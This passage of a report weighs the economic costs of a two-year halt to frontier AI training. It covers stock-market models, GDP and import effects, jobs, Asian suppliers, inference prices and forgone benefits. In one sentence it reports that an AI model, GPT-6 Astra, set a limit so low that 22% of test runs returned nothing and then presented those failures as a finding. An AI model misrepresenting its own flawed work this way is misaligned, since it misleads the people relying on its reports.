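Power contracts last longest. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power and data-centre agreements run for 20 years, compared with five for its Broadcom chip leases. A two-year halt would take up 40% of a chip lease but only 10% of a 20-year power contract. The owner of a gas plant built for one data centre could therefore wait out a halt more easily than the owner of the chips, as long as Anthropic kept paying. If Anthropic stopped, the plant might have no other customer nearby.

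Some of these losses would eventually reach households. Ramzanali points out that private credit funds, which make many of the loans, invest money for pension schemes, life insurers and retirement accounts. He proposes that the government turn stranded data centres into a public cloud. That would keep the equipment in use, but how much the lenders recovered would depend on the price the government paid.

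## How hard would share prices and the wider economy be hit?

The fullest estimate of a halt's effect on the stock market comes from Peter McCluskey, the investor who writes Bayesian Investor. In May 2026 he modelled a two-year pause, partly out of concern for his own AI shares. His median estimate is that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would fall 27.8% at once and still be down 17.6% a year later. The wider economy would probably lose much less than shareholders, because much of the equipment that American companies would stop buying is imported.

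### McCluskey's model of a pause

In McCluskey's scenario, governments start to treat AI as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons in late 2027, and from the start of 2028 an international agency severely restricts AI development for two years. Spending on training falls by 90%, and capabilities improve at a fifth of the pace they would without regulation. Other high-performance computing slows by 15%, because officials cannot perfectly separate it from the research they want to stop. Cheaper compute attracts some extra demand for inference. Investors expect development to resume in 2030 but have little confidence that governments will allow it at full speed.

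| Sector | Value before the pause, $ trillion | Immediate change | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | 8 | −56% | −50% |
| Hyperscalers | 22 | −34% | −24% |
| Frontier developers | 3 | −69% | −64% |
| AI applications | 4 | −44% | −34% |
| Companies outside AI | 35 | −12% | −1% |
| Total | 72 | −28% | −18% |

The total loss is $20 trillion at first and $12.7 trillion after a year. Companies outside AI account for more than half of the recovery. McCluskey assumes that investors would briefly overreact as they became more cautious and as brokers demanded repayment from people who had bought shares with borrowed money. He labels the total "S&P 500", although it includes frontier developers such as OpenAI that are not in the index. Without them, the immediate fall would be 26%.

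His output also includes an "implied" loss of $839.51 trillion for the AI sector, which is best ignored because it is nearly twelve times the value of all the shares in the model. It is also 7.5 times his figure for the present value of lost AI revenue, which already adds up the losses of every year to 2040. The sector losses in the table are far smaller.

McCluskey also changed his main assumptions one at a time. The middle value of each gives the 27.8% fall.

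| Assumption | Milder case | Fall in S&P 500 | Harsher case | Fall in S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's importance to economic growth | One technology among several | 22.5% | The dominant source of growth | 31.8% |
| Dependence of AI's near-term value on new training | Low | 22.2% | High | 31.2% |
| Growth in available compute | 40% a year | 24.1% | 80% a year | 30.8% |
| Progress allowed after the pause | 75% of the unregulated rate | 24.5% | 30% of the unregulated rate | 30.3% |
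| Length of the pause | One year | 27.5% | Four years | 29.6% |
| Amount of easily automated work left | Little | 27.1% | Plenty | 28.4% |

Quadrupling the length of the pause adds only about two percentage points to the fall, apparently because AI revenue starts growing again after the first year. McCluskey expects it to slip by 2% in the first year of the pause but grow by 33% in the second, almost as fast as the 38% he expects in 2030 under moderate regulation. Investors therefore lose little more from a longer pause than from the regulation they expect to follow it. Stricter rules after the pause matter more than its length because they slow growth in every later year.

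His results therefore mostly measure the cost of slower AI growth in the 2030s. Without a pause, annual AI revenue in his model rises from $350 billion in 2025 to $200 trillion in 2040, more than the world produces in a year today. With a pause, it reaches $26 trillion. Less than 1% of the revenue lost by 2040 is lost during the two-year pause.

A pause would lower share prices less if investors doubted that AI revenue would ever approach $200 trillion, because prices would reflect less expected growth. McCluskey describes his growth assumptions as a guess at what markets will believe in 2028, after AI's power has surprised them. The milder cases are a better guide to a halt that began sooner, before any such surprise. The estimated fall is 18.9% when AI's importance and dependence on new training are both low, compared with 35.9% when both are high.

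The reference case also differs from his scenario in what happens after the halt. If investors trusted that developers could resume training without new limits, the fall should be smaller than the 24.5% he calculates for light regulation. He did not model that case, but extending the trend in his results would give a fall of roughly 21%.

### The market's reaction to talk of a slowdown

14 September 2026 was the first trading day after Amodei called for slower model development and Altman backed him. The S&P 500 fell 0.5% that day, Nvidia 3.4% and the memory-chip maker Micron 5.3%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). Among suppliers abroad, SK Hynix lost more than 6% and Samsung 4%, while SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 10%, according to ifeng's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026).

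The companies that buy the chips did better. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each rose between 1% and 2% that morning, while an index of chip shares fell almost 6%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said that if progress slowed, the hyperscalers could stop adding data centres and collect the returns on those they had. Amazon's cash flow surged similarly when it cut back on building warehouses after the pandemic.

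Luria's argument conflicts with McCluskey's estimate of a 34% fall for hyperscalers. If investors had in mind the pause McCluskey describes, and nothing else moved prices that day, the 0.5% drop in the S&P 500 would mean they had raised the probability of that pause by about two percentage points, since a pause that was certain to happen would lower the index by 27.8%. The drop in chip shares would imply a rise of about eleven points, but the gains at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would imply that a pause had become less likely. Investors therefore either expected something much milder than his pause or disagreed with him about who would lose from it.

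Both explanations are plausible. Luria doubted that a real slowdown was coming, because no developer had announced a moratorium on training. A halt would hurt hyperscalers in ways that slower progress would not. Cloud prices would fall as developers gave up chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft would lose money on their stakes in Anthropic. Another analyst, Dan Ives, expected Meta and others to use a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up, which a general halt would prevent.

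Other news makes the day hard to interpret. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) lists rising oil prices, high bond yields and a market-implied 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week. But those pressures affected most companies, so they do not easily explain why chipmakers fell while some of their largest customers rose. That difference is reasonable evidence that a halt would hit chipmakers harder than other large listed companies, as McCluskey's model also predicts.

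### The sell-off of October and November

AI shares fell much further later in the autumn. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite reached a record on 6 October. On 5 November, two days after Democrats swept the US midterm elections, it dropped 5.5% and ended nearly 12% below that record, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Nvidia lost 9% that day and its rival AMD lost 17%. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that shares in two neoclouds, CoreWeave and Nebius, had lost at least half their value in a month.

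Many accounts attributed the drop to politics. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) cited fear that Congress and the states would restrict AI and data centres. Voters had just backed limits on data centres in most local ballot measures on the subject, and analysts at the bank UBS thought construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the US capacity planned for 2028.

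MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, call this a rewriting of history. They argue that AI shares were already falling because investors had recognised that revenue would not match spending. They cite a 14 October estimate by Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue.

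The dates partly support them. If the Nasdaq was nearly 12% below its record after a 5.5% drop, it had already lost almost 7% before 5 November. Some of the earlier losses had little to do with regulation. In the last week of October, Alphabet had its worst day on record, falling 13% after growth in search advertising slowed (Lang and Uberti, 2026, *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*). The next day, Intel fell 29% after forecasting weak sales of personal computers.

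Election news clearly moved prices as well. On 4 November the Dow Jones index rose 3%, but the power company Vistra fell 14% and Vertiv, which makes data-centre equipment, fell 13% on fears of building bans, according to *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026). Weak returns and fear of regulation also made each other worse. For example, a neocloud that already struggles to borrow has more to lose from a delayed permit than Amazon.

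The sell-off therefore helps in judging how far AI shares can fall, but it is less useful for judging a training halt, because investors feared limits on new buildings, which would leave training legal. Losses were also fairly narrow. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft fell only 2% to 3% on 5 November, and four of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose.

### How much would have come anyway?

McCluskey assumes that share prices before the pause are not a bubble. If they are, people would blame the halt for some losses that investors would have suffered anyway.

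Gartner's figures suggest that write-downs could be large. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, reported that data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by 2030 to cover announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. Gartner expects at most $3.6 trillion and warns that owners may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of assets by then. The shortfall overstates the eventual loss, because chips and buildings bought in 2029 will keep generating revenue after 2030. Gartner thinks owners might reach the 12% return at the end of 2032 at the earliest.

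By comparison, AI revenue in McCluskey's scenario without a pause totals $9.3 trillion from 2026 to 2030. His measure is broader than Gartner's, which counts only revenue that reaches data-centre owners, so differing definitions explain part of the gap. But if Gartner is right, AI shares should fall with or without a halt.

Suppose a halt cut a hyperscaler's share price from $100 to $66, as in McCluskey's model, but even without it disappointing returns would have reduced the price to $80 over the same two years. The halt would be responsible for $14 of the $34 loss. It might be responsible for even less if it stopped the company from building data centres that would never have paid for themselves. MacCarthy and Klaus quote the analyst Paul Kedrosky as saying that the backlash against data centres "might save them from themselves".

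A halt with little notice, however, could turn a gradual correction into a crash, even if share prices ended up at the same level. Investors can absorb a loss spread over two years more easily than the same loss in a week, when lenders call in loans and frightened shareholders sell whatever they can.

### Why half of US growth can shrink to 0.3 points

Estimates of AI's contribution to US economic growth vary widely. Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* attributes 1.3 percentage points of the roughly 2% growth over three quarters to AI investment, while PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reports a lower estimate from August. An AI pullback may do less damage than these figures suggest. Neil Shearing, chief economist of the research firm Capital Economics, estimates that it would take only about 0.3 points off US growth, according to EconoTimes'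 *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026).

Imports explain most of the difference. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, and statisticians calculate it by adding consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports. Suppose an American company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million on servers from Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $75 million, so GDP rises by $25 million. Cancelling the project would reduce American output by $25 million and output abroad by most of the rest. Counting only the investment would wrongly attribute the whole $100 million to American growth.

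Using official US data, the economist Menzie Chinn found in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) that imports of computers and chips largely offset investment in computers and software. After the government revised both figures upwards, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) put their contributions to growth at about equal and opposite. His comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations. American workers do that building, so the boom still adds something to US output.

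Imports of AI equipment have roughly no net effect on measured GDP. The accounts subtract them as imports but add the same equipment as investment once a company installs it, or as stock while it waits in a warehouse. Some reports still describe AI spending as a drag on growth. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) relays a calculation that these imports took about 1.5 points off third-quarter growth, which still reached an annual rate of 4.3%. Companies had hurried to bring in equipment before a new tariff took effect in December. The 1.5-point figure leaves out the offsetting investment and stock.

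If imports offset about three quarters of AI investment, Apollo's 1.3 points fall to 0.3, which matches Shearing's estimate. The match is partly coincidence, because Apollo measured past growth over nine months, while Shearing estimated a future loss.

A calculation closer to the reference case starts from the size of the spending. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026) puts hyperscalers' capital expenditure at an average of 1.9% of US GDP over 2022 to 2029, compared with 1.1% for the telecoms boom around 2000 and 2.3% for the railways after 1865. Analysts expect $892 billion in 2026, closer to 3% of US GDP, but some of that pays for sites abroad. The table assumes that US AI investment is 2% of GDP. It applies the two falls in chip orders calculated earlier for the first year of a halt, which are 37% if demand for permitted uses keeps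 growing as fast as compute has grown recently and 85% if it grows much more slowly.

| Fall in AI investment | Loss before counting imports | Loss if half is imported | Loss if three quarters is imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 0.7% of GDP | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 85% | 1.7% of GDP | 0.9% | 0.4% |

These losses are relative to a year without a halt, and none of them alone would push a normally growing economy into recession. The estimates are probably too high for the first year, because construction firms would finish many half-built sites. But the table leaves out the further losses that would follow as builders and electricians with less work spent less.

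### Jobs

The direct job losses would probably be modest. Stephen Brown, also of Capital Economics, argues that technology companies have hired few people for the boom, so a pullback would put few of their jobs at risk. Brown adds that data centres take so long to build that current projects would keep going for some time, provided demand for AI services stayed firm.

Construction workers are more exposed. Data centres made up $41 billion, or nearly 46%, of private office construction in the United States in 2025, according to a trade association's study that Hong cites. Ten years earlier the share was below 5%. This spending is a small part of the whole economy, but a town that relies on one large site could lose many well-paid jobs if the site closes or fails to open.

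A halt would not necessarily protect workers whose jobs AI might take. Existing models would stay on sale, and lower prices could encourage employers to automate more work with them, though the halt would delay better models that could replace more workers. Federal Reserve staff find that AI's effects on the labour market have been small and mixed so far (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026).

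### When shareholders spend less

In October Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, warned that if the United States had a moratorium, "we will be in a recession", because so much of the economy depended on AI construction. He was discussing a moratorium on data centres rather than on AI training, which would stop much of the building outright (Compute Forecast, *BlackRock’s Larry Fink Warns AI Data Center Halt Risks Recession*, 2026). BlackRock also invests in such projects. The import figures count against his reasoning, but a fall in share prices could still start a recession.

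People spend less when their shares lose value, which economists call the wealth effect. Chinn uses an estimate by Bigot and Espic, published by the Banque de France, that American households cut their spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. By the same estimate, rising share prices supplied about half of the 2% growth in US consumption in 2025. The table uses the 2.7-cent estimate to calculate the fall in spending for three sizes of loss, assuming that American households own all the shares and spend about $22 trillion a year.

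| Fall in share values | Cut in household spending | Share of household spending |
|---|---|---|
| $3 trillion, close to the loss on 5 November | $81 billion | 0.4% |
| $12.7 trillion, McCluskey's loss after one year | $343 billion | 1.6% |
| $20 trillion, McCluskey's immediate loss | $540 billion | 2.5% |

Consumption grew 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. A loss like November's would barely slow that growth, and Chinn concludes that the effect would not turn US growth negative. A lasting $20 trillion loss could cancel a year of consumption growth.

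Foreigners would bear part of that loss, so American spending would fall less. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, has estimated that a crash on the scale of the dot-com collapse would cost American households $20 trillion and foreign investors $15 trillion, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. If American households bore the same share of McCluskey's $20 trillion, they would lose about $11 trillion and cut their spending by roughly $310 billion, or 1.4%. They would also spread the cut over several quarters, and some of the goods they stopped buying would be imports.

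On these figures, the fall in share prices could reduce American output more than the fall in data-centre spending. A mild reaction like September's would leave the economy growing. If McCluskey is right about share prices, and chip orders fall by 85%, the two effects together could take about 2% off GDP and bring growth close to zero.

Financial trouble would add to this. The IMF's October 2026 Global Financial Stability Report warned that weaker AI investment or profits could reduce the value of assets linked to the sector, EconoTimes reports. Losses on loans and contracts would make lenders more cautious. Chinn adds that a disorderly fall in markets creates uncertainty, which makes companies and households postpone spending. Shearing points out that bank lending plays a smaller role in the AI boom than it did in housing before the 2008 crisis. That makes a banking crisis less likely, though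 private funds and insurers would still take losses.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Cancelled equipment orders would reduce GDP more in the countries that make the equipment than in the United States. When an American company cancels an order for Taiwanese servers, the fall in US imports offsets the fall in US investment, but Taiwan loses an export. A $10 billion cut in orders is about 0.03% of US GDP but about 1% of Taiwan's, before subtracting parts that Taiwanese firms buy from other countries. Shearing expects a pullback to affect Taiwan and South Korea more than the United States.

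Shearing notes that American firms made much more of the equipment during the dot-com boom than they do now, so they lost more of the orders when it ended. *AI-related inputs drove U.S. businesses' import growth in 2025* (Monroe, 2026) finds that AI goods account for most of the recent growth in the inputs that American businesses import.

Stock markets already reflect this exposure. On 5 November South Korea's main index closed down 5.28% after trading halts, and Taiwan's fell 3.2%. South Korea would suffer particularly if memory prices dropped, because Samsung and SK Hynix are among the largest makers of memory chips. Governments negotiating a treaty to halt training would therefore be asking Taiwan and South Korea to give up a large part of their exports to reduce a risk that American and Chinese developers create.

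### Cheaper borrowing, memory and power

A halt would help other businesses and households because AI companies would buy less, easing some of the competition for loans, chips and electricity.

Lower interest rates are the largest possible gain from a pause and the hardest to estimate. McCluskey expects rates of roughly 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without one. Both are well above the roughly 5% yield on ten-year US government bonds in September 2026, because he expects AI to speed up growth and create a huge demand for capital. Borrowers benefit in his model because rates rise less than they would without a pause, so someone who expects ordinary growth should expect a smaller gain.

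There is some evidence that AI has displaced other investment. McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* finds that spending on data centres tripled in the three years after ChatGPT's launch, while total productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP because other kinds fell. If AI companies outbid other borrowers, a halt would make loans cheaper and let some of the displaced projects go ahead. But other investment may have fallen for unrelated reasons, such as tariffs or weak demand, in which case cheaper loans would revive less of it. Oil prices were also pushing inflation up in the autumn of 2026, which limits how far the Federal Reserve could cut rates.

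The effect on memory chips is clearer. Carollo and colleagues find that prices have climbed in sectors that supply data centres directly, including memory. Intel blamed expensive memory for its weak forecast for personal computers. Computers and phones should become cheaper if cloud companies buy fewer servers. Prices might fall less than one would expect from the drop in AI orders, because companies would still want memory-rich chips to run inference for customers, which needs a great deal of memory.

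Electricity bills probably wouldn't fall much at first. A chip switched from research to serving customers still draws power, so only idle chips and cancelled data centres would reduce demand. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that US residential electricity costs rose almost 30% on average between 2021 and 2025, and that utilities are projected to invest $1.4 trillion from 2025 to 2030. A halt could slow later increases by making some of that investment unnecessary.

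A halt to training could also leave households paying for power lines and plants that nobody needs. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School expects some utilities to ask regulators to recover those costs from every customer if data centres close. Nearly 30 US states have proposed or approved special rates for large users, and under some of these schemes a data centre pays a charge if it leaves before its contract ends. Customers in states without such protection are at greater risk of higher bills.

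### A halt is not the same as a slump

Most of these estimates describe a general pullback in AI investment. A training halt would have many of the same effects but could leave demand for inference intact, which matters for almost everyone involved.

| | Training halt with firm demand | General AI slump |
|---|---|---|
| First change | Developers must stop capability research | Investors or customers lose faith in AI's returns |
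| Inference | Customers keep buying, perhaps more at lower prices | Customers may cut back too |
| Cloud companies | Build less and sell the capacity they have | Build less and struggle to sell what they have |
| Relief for other buyers of power and memory | Limited, because most chips keep running | Larger, because more chips stand idle |

Capital Economics forecasts slower growth without recession, provided that demand for AI services is firm. MacCarthy and Klaus doubt that demand will keep growing as it has. They report that companies are moving from expensive frontier models to open-weight ones and limiting employees' use of AI. Goldman Sachs has barred non-engineers from advanced AI tools. Such caution might cost developers less during a halt than it would today, because lower prices would let customers buy more. But it weakens the case that customers would quickly use the compute freed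 from training.

A halt could also come during a slump. Capital Economics forecasts that, even without a halt, AI investment will grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028, the year McCluskey's pause begins. If so, a halt in 2028 would have less investment to cut, but it would add capacity to a market where customers were already buying less.

The earlier pricing formula gives a sense of the combined effect. Suppose a slump reduces the amount of inference that customers want at any given price by 20%, and the price elasticity of demand is 0.8. If the world's supply didn't change, price and revenue would both fall by 24%. If a halt also raised supply by 29%, the price would fall by 45% and revenue by 29%, with most of the lost revenue due to the slump.

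## What would society lose by working longer with existing models?

During a halt, people would go without whatever better models might have done for them, even if share prices and chip orders later recovered. Companies, laboratories and households could still use existing models more widely and more skilfully, and a halt might even encourage them to. But it would delay more capable models that do work no machine could do before. The loss to society depends on the value of using existing models better, the value of new ones, and how quickly the gains from new models build on one another.

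### Why a cheap first year proves little

Suppose an economy produces $100 today and grows by 2% a year without further help from AI. In the slow case, better models raise growth by a tenth of a percentage point each year until it reaches 2.5%. In the fast case, growth is 3% in the first year, then 5%, 8%, 12% and 16%, and 20% from the sixth year on. In both cases, a two-year halt keeps growth at 2% for two years, and growth then follows the same path two years late.

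| Year | Slow case, no halt | Slow case, halt | Loss | Fast case, no halt | Fast case, halt | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $102.1 | $102.0 | 0.1% | $103.0 | $102.0 | 1% |
| 2 | $104.3 | $104.0 | 0.3% | $108.2 | $104.0 | 4% |
| 5 | $112.0 | $111.1 | 0.9% | $151.7 | $121.5 | 20% |
| 10 | $126.8 | $125.5 | 1.0% | $377.6 | $272.8 | 28% |

By year ten, the delayed economy has had two more years of 2% growth and two fewer years at the top rate than the economy without a halt. If the top rate is 2.5%, its output is only about 1% lower as a result. If the top rate is 20%, its output is more than a quarter lower, even though the halt seemed to have almost no effect in its first year. McCluskey's model has the same pattern, with less than 1% of the AI revenue forgone by 2040 lost during the pause itself.

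One reason AI's gains might compound, according to Epoch AI, is that a developer trains a model once and can then run any number of copies, so better training makes every copy more productive. In Epoch AI's formula, the amount of work AI does is proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*, where *I* is inference compute, *T* is the compute used to train the model, and *c* measures how much more work each unit of inference compute does as training compute rises. Epoch AI earlier estimated *c* at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. At that value, doubling inference compute doubles the work done, and doubling training compute as well quadruples it.

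By this formula, a halt would give customers more at first and less later. A developer that moved its research chips to serving customers would immediately raise *I* by a factor of 2.11, as calculated earlier, while *T* stayed fixed. Suppose inference compute then grew 2.6-fold a year with or without a halt, and training compute grew at the same rate without one. If *c* is 1, a developer that kept training would catch up after about nine months and be doing 3.2 times as much work as the one that stopped after two years. If *c* is 0.5, it would need 19 months to catch up and be only 23% ahead after two years. The calculation leaves out improvements in training methods, which would add to the loss. It also assumes that customers have a use for all this work and that the trade-off between training and inference holds throughout, though Epoch AI expects it to break down eventually.

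### What people have yet to get from existing models

AI has so far done little for measured productivity. MacCarthy and Klaus cite a November report in which the Bank of England credits AI with about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of annual productivity growth since early 2024, or at most roughly half a percent in total. Companies may have been slow to use capable models, in which case they could still gain most of the benefit during a halt. Or the models may still fall short of what most jobs require, in which case companies need better ones.

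Customers' choices offer some support for the first explanation. MacCarthy and Klaus report that spending on Fable 5, then Anthropic's most expensive model, levelled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that its successor, Fable 5.2, is no better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) finds that Fable 5.2 is not worth its price for many tasks. A halt would ease this problem, because cheaper inference would make the best existing model worth using for more tasks.

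Companies also have to reorganise their work around AI. MacCarthy and Klaus draw on the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology that businesses will take decades to absorb. If so, two years without new models would barely hold back a company that has yet to use existing ones well. Rapid progress can even slow adoption. A robot maker, for example, has reason to postpone mass production if next year's model may learn new tasks much faster. A halt would remove that reason to wait, at least until the restart came near.

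Better tools can get more out of a given model. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes tests in which each AI agent had a desktop with over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work and sent it back for revision. This improved the results and allowed larger budgets to produce better work. Developers could make many more improvements of this kind during a halt.

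Further cuts in the cost of running models are less certain, because some of them come from training new models. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's Opus 5 is cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a lower price than the previous version's and output up to 30% faster. Engineers could keep improving the software that runs existing models, but customers would stop getting new models that are better and cheaper. This would also affect people who never buy the most expensive model, because they benefit from frontier research some months later, at a lower price.

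MacCarthy and Klaus think that slower progress at the frontier would itself lead developers to focus more on useful applications. In their view, OpenAI and Anthropic spend vast sums on training because each fears that the other will gain a decisive lead. If data centres become scarce, training becomes more expensive, and a rival is less likely to win customers by training more. Both companies could then spend less on training and more on inference.

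MacCarthy and Klaus make this argument about a slowdown in building, but it fits a training halt better. A halt would require every developer it covered to stop racing and would free compute for applications, whereas a building slowdown only makes compute scarcer. People who can fit AI to particular jobs also seem to be in demand. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. MacCarthy and Klaus concede that concentrating on inference may not work as a business strategy. Their case also depends on the stronger premise that existing models are capable enough for almost all normal business uses.

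### What new models have added

The Remote Labor Index is a good test of that premise because it uses projects that clients paid freelancers to do. It contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. They include architecture, product design, animation, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

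*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced the index of that name in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety measured 15.8% for Fable 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November.

| Date | Best agent's automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

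If a two-year halt had begun in October 2025, customers would have had to work until October 2027 with models that failed nearly all of these projects. Better tools would have helped, and they account for part of the rise to 15.8%, since the Center for AI Safety improved its tools while testing new models. But the model made a large difference even with similar tools. Fable 5 succeeded on nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, although its budget per project was also three times as large. In November, Anthropic's everyday model, Opus 5.5, scored about 21%, surpassing Fable 5's result from July.

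Cheaper inference could make up for some of the missing capability. The projects were worth $600 on average, and the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each. At its success rate of 15.8%, that comes to as much as $950 per acceptable result. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same spending would come to about $360. But if the price of inference fell by 61%, as calculated earlier for a single developer facing an elasticity of 0.8, Fable 5 could produce an acceptable result for about $370 without any new training.

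The client would still need a person to spend time separating the good work from the bad. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge accepted two to three times as many projects as the human evaluators did. Lower prices also don't help with tasks that a model always fails. Some of these tasks, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, take a professional little time.

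Tests on office work show why a modest improvement in a model can matter so much. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, which still counted as failure because a person had to find and fix the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. But Fable 5.1 had become reliable enough at basic charts for Epoch AI to automate part of that work. A company saves much more once it can stop checking every result, and a halt would keep many tasks just short of that point.

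*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees. These failures make it harder to blame the small productivity gains on slow adoption alone. Existing models have plenty of unused potential, but MacCarthy and Klaus go too far in calling them capable enough for almost all business uses.

### Like pausing electricity in 1880?

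Some opponents of a pause compare it to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was only one technology, but most later ones came to depend on it. By the same reasoning, AI that can replace human labour could raise economic growth tenfold and produce most new inventions, so stopping it would be like stopping technology itself. Supporters of a pause often say they favour technological progress and make an exception only for AI, but the larger AI's share of growth becomes, the more growth society would lose by making that exception.

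A halt could delay advances in science and medicine. Fist and colleagues list new cures among the possible benefits of more advanced AI. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model. Before their release, that model had solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. If a better model would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, and a halt delayed that treatment by two years, 200,000 people who might have lived would die. Later growth could not reverse those deaths.

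Researchers could keep using existing models during a training halt. A comparable rule in 1880 would have stopped work on better generators but let engineers keep wiring cities with the ones they had. Laboratories could use the compute freed from training to run today's models on more problems. Fist and colleagues suggest moving resources from the riskiest research to applied systems like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. New treatments need clinical trials, which take years however good the model is, so a two-year halt might delay some treatments by less than two years.

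Some people expect growth to exceed 5% a year even if AI stayed at its 2027 level, largely because companies would adapt existing models to robots. Others doubt this because training robots also takes a lot of compute. In the fast case above, even with 5% growth during the two halt years, output in year ten would be 23% lower than without the halt if growth later reached 20%.

Supporters of a pause can also answer that society would still get the gains later. In the fast case, the delayed economy reaches the undelayed economy's year-ten output before the end of year twelve. That is a good answer for people who would only become rich a little later, but it does not help patients who die in the meantime. It also assumes that governments let training resume on time.

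The most important reply is that a serious accident could reduce growth more than a pause would. Fist and colleagues argue that sustaining rapid progress may require reducing risks. Visible harm could also lead to the hasty bans they warn about, which would block useful AI along with dangerous research. On this view, the realistic alternative to a planned halt may be an accident followed by a longer, more poorly designed halt.

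### How much risk reduction would justify the delay?

The year-ten losses allow a rough comparison between a halt and an accident. Suppose an accident would halve output, and a halt would remove all risk of it. In the slow case, where the halt lowers output by 1%, it would be worthwhile on output alone if the accident were at least 2% likely. In the fast case, where the halt lowers it by 28%, the accident would have to be about 55% likely. If the accident would destroy the whole economy, the required chances fall to 1% and 28%.

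Economists disagree about which case is closer to the truth, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises the range of views. Daron Acemoglu estimates modest near-term productivity gains, while other models allow for explosive growth if AI automates enough work, including AI research. Tom Davidson finds that automated AI research would produce such growth only under demanding conditions. Charles Jones contrasts an explosive future with one in which the tasks AI cannot do hold growth back by limiting the value of the tasks it can do.

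The faster AI would make the economy grow, the more society loses with each year of delay. But many of the people who expect fast growth also expect models to become dangerous sooner, which strengthens the case for a halt. Someone who expects only modest gains from AI should expect to lose little from a halt, but may also see less need for one.

Output does not measure everything at stake. An accident could kill people as well as destroy income, which lowers the risk needed to justify a halt. Extra income also matters less to people who are already rich, which lowers it further, since in the fast case even the delayed economy is 2.7 times its present size after ten years. Faster medical progress raises the risk needed, because people may value extra years of healthy life far more than what those years add to output.

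A halt also reduces risk only as far as people use the time well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes a scenario in which a delay devoted to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of five years' services. The 75% is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan distinguishes the danger of advancing to a stronger model, which a pause removes while it lasts, from the danger of using the current one, which continues. If lower prices led people to use existing models more, some of that remaining danger might grow.

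### Who would wait

The people harmed by the delay are often not the ones who would gain most from a safer future. Someone with an incurable disease could die waiting two years for a treatment, and has fewer years to benefit from lower risk. A healthy young person can wait for the same treatment and has much more to lose from a catastrophe. People not yet born have no reason to mind the delay if they get the benefits anyway.

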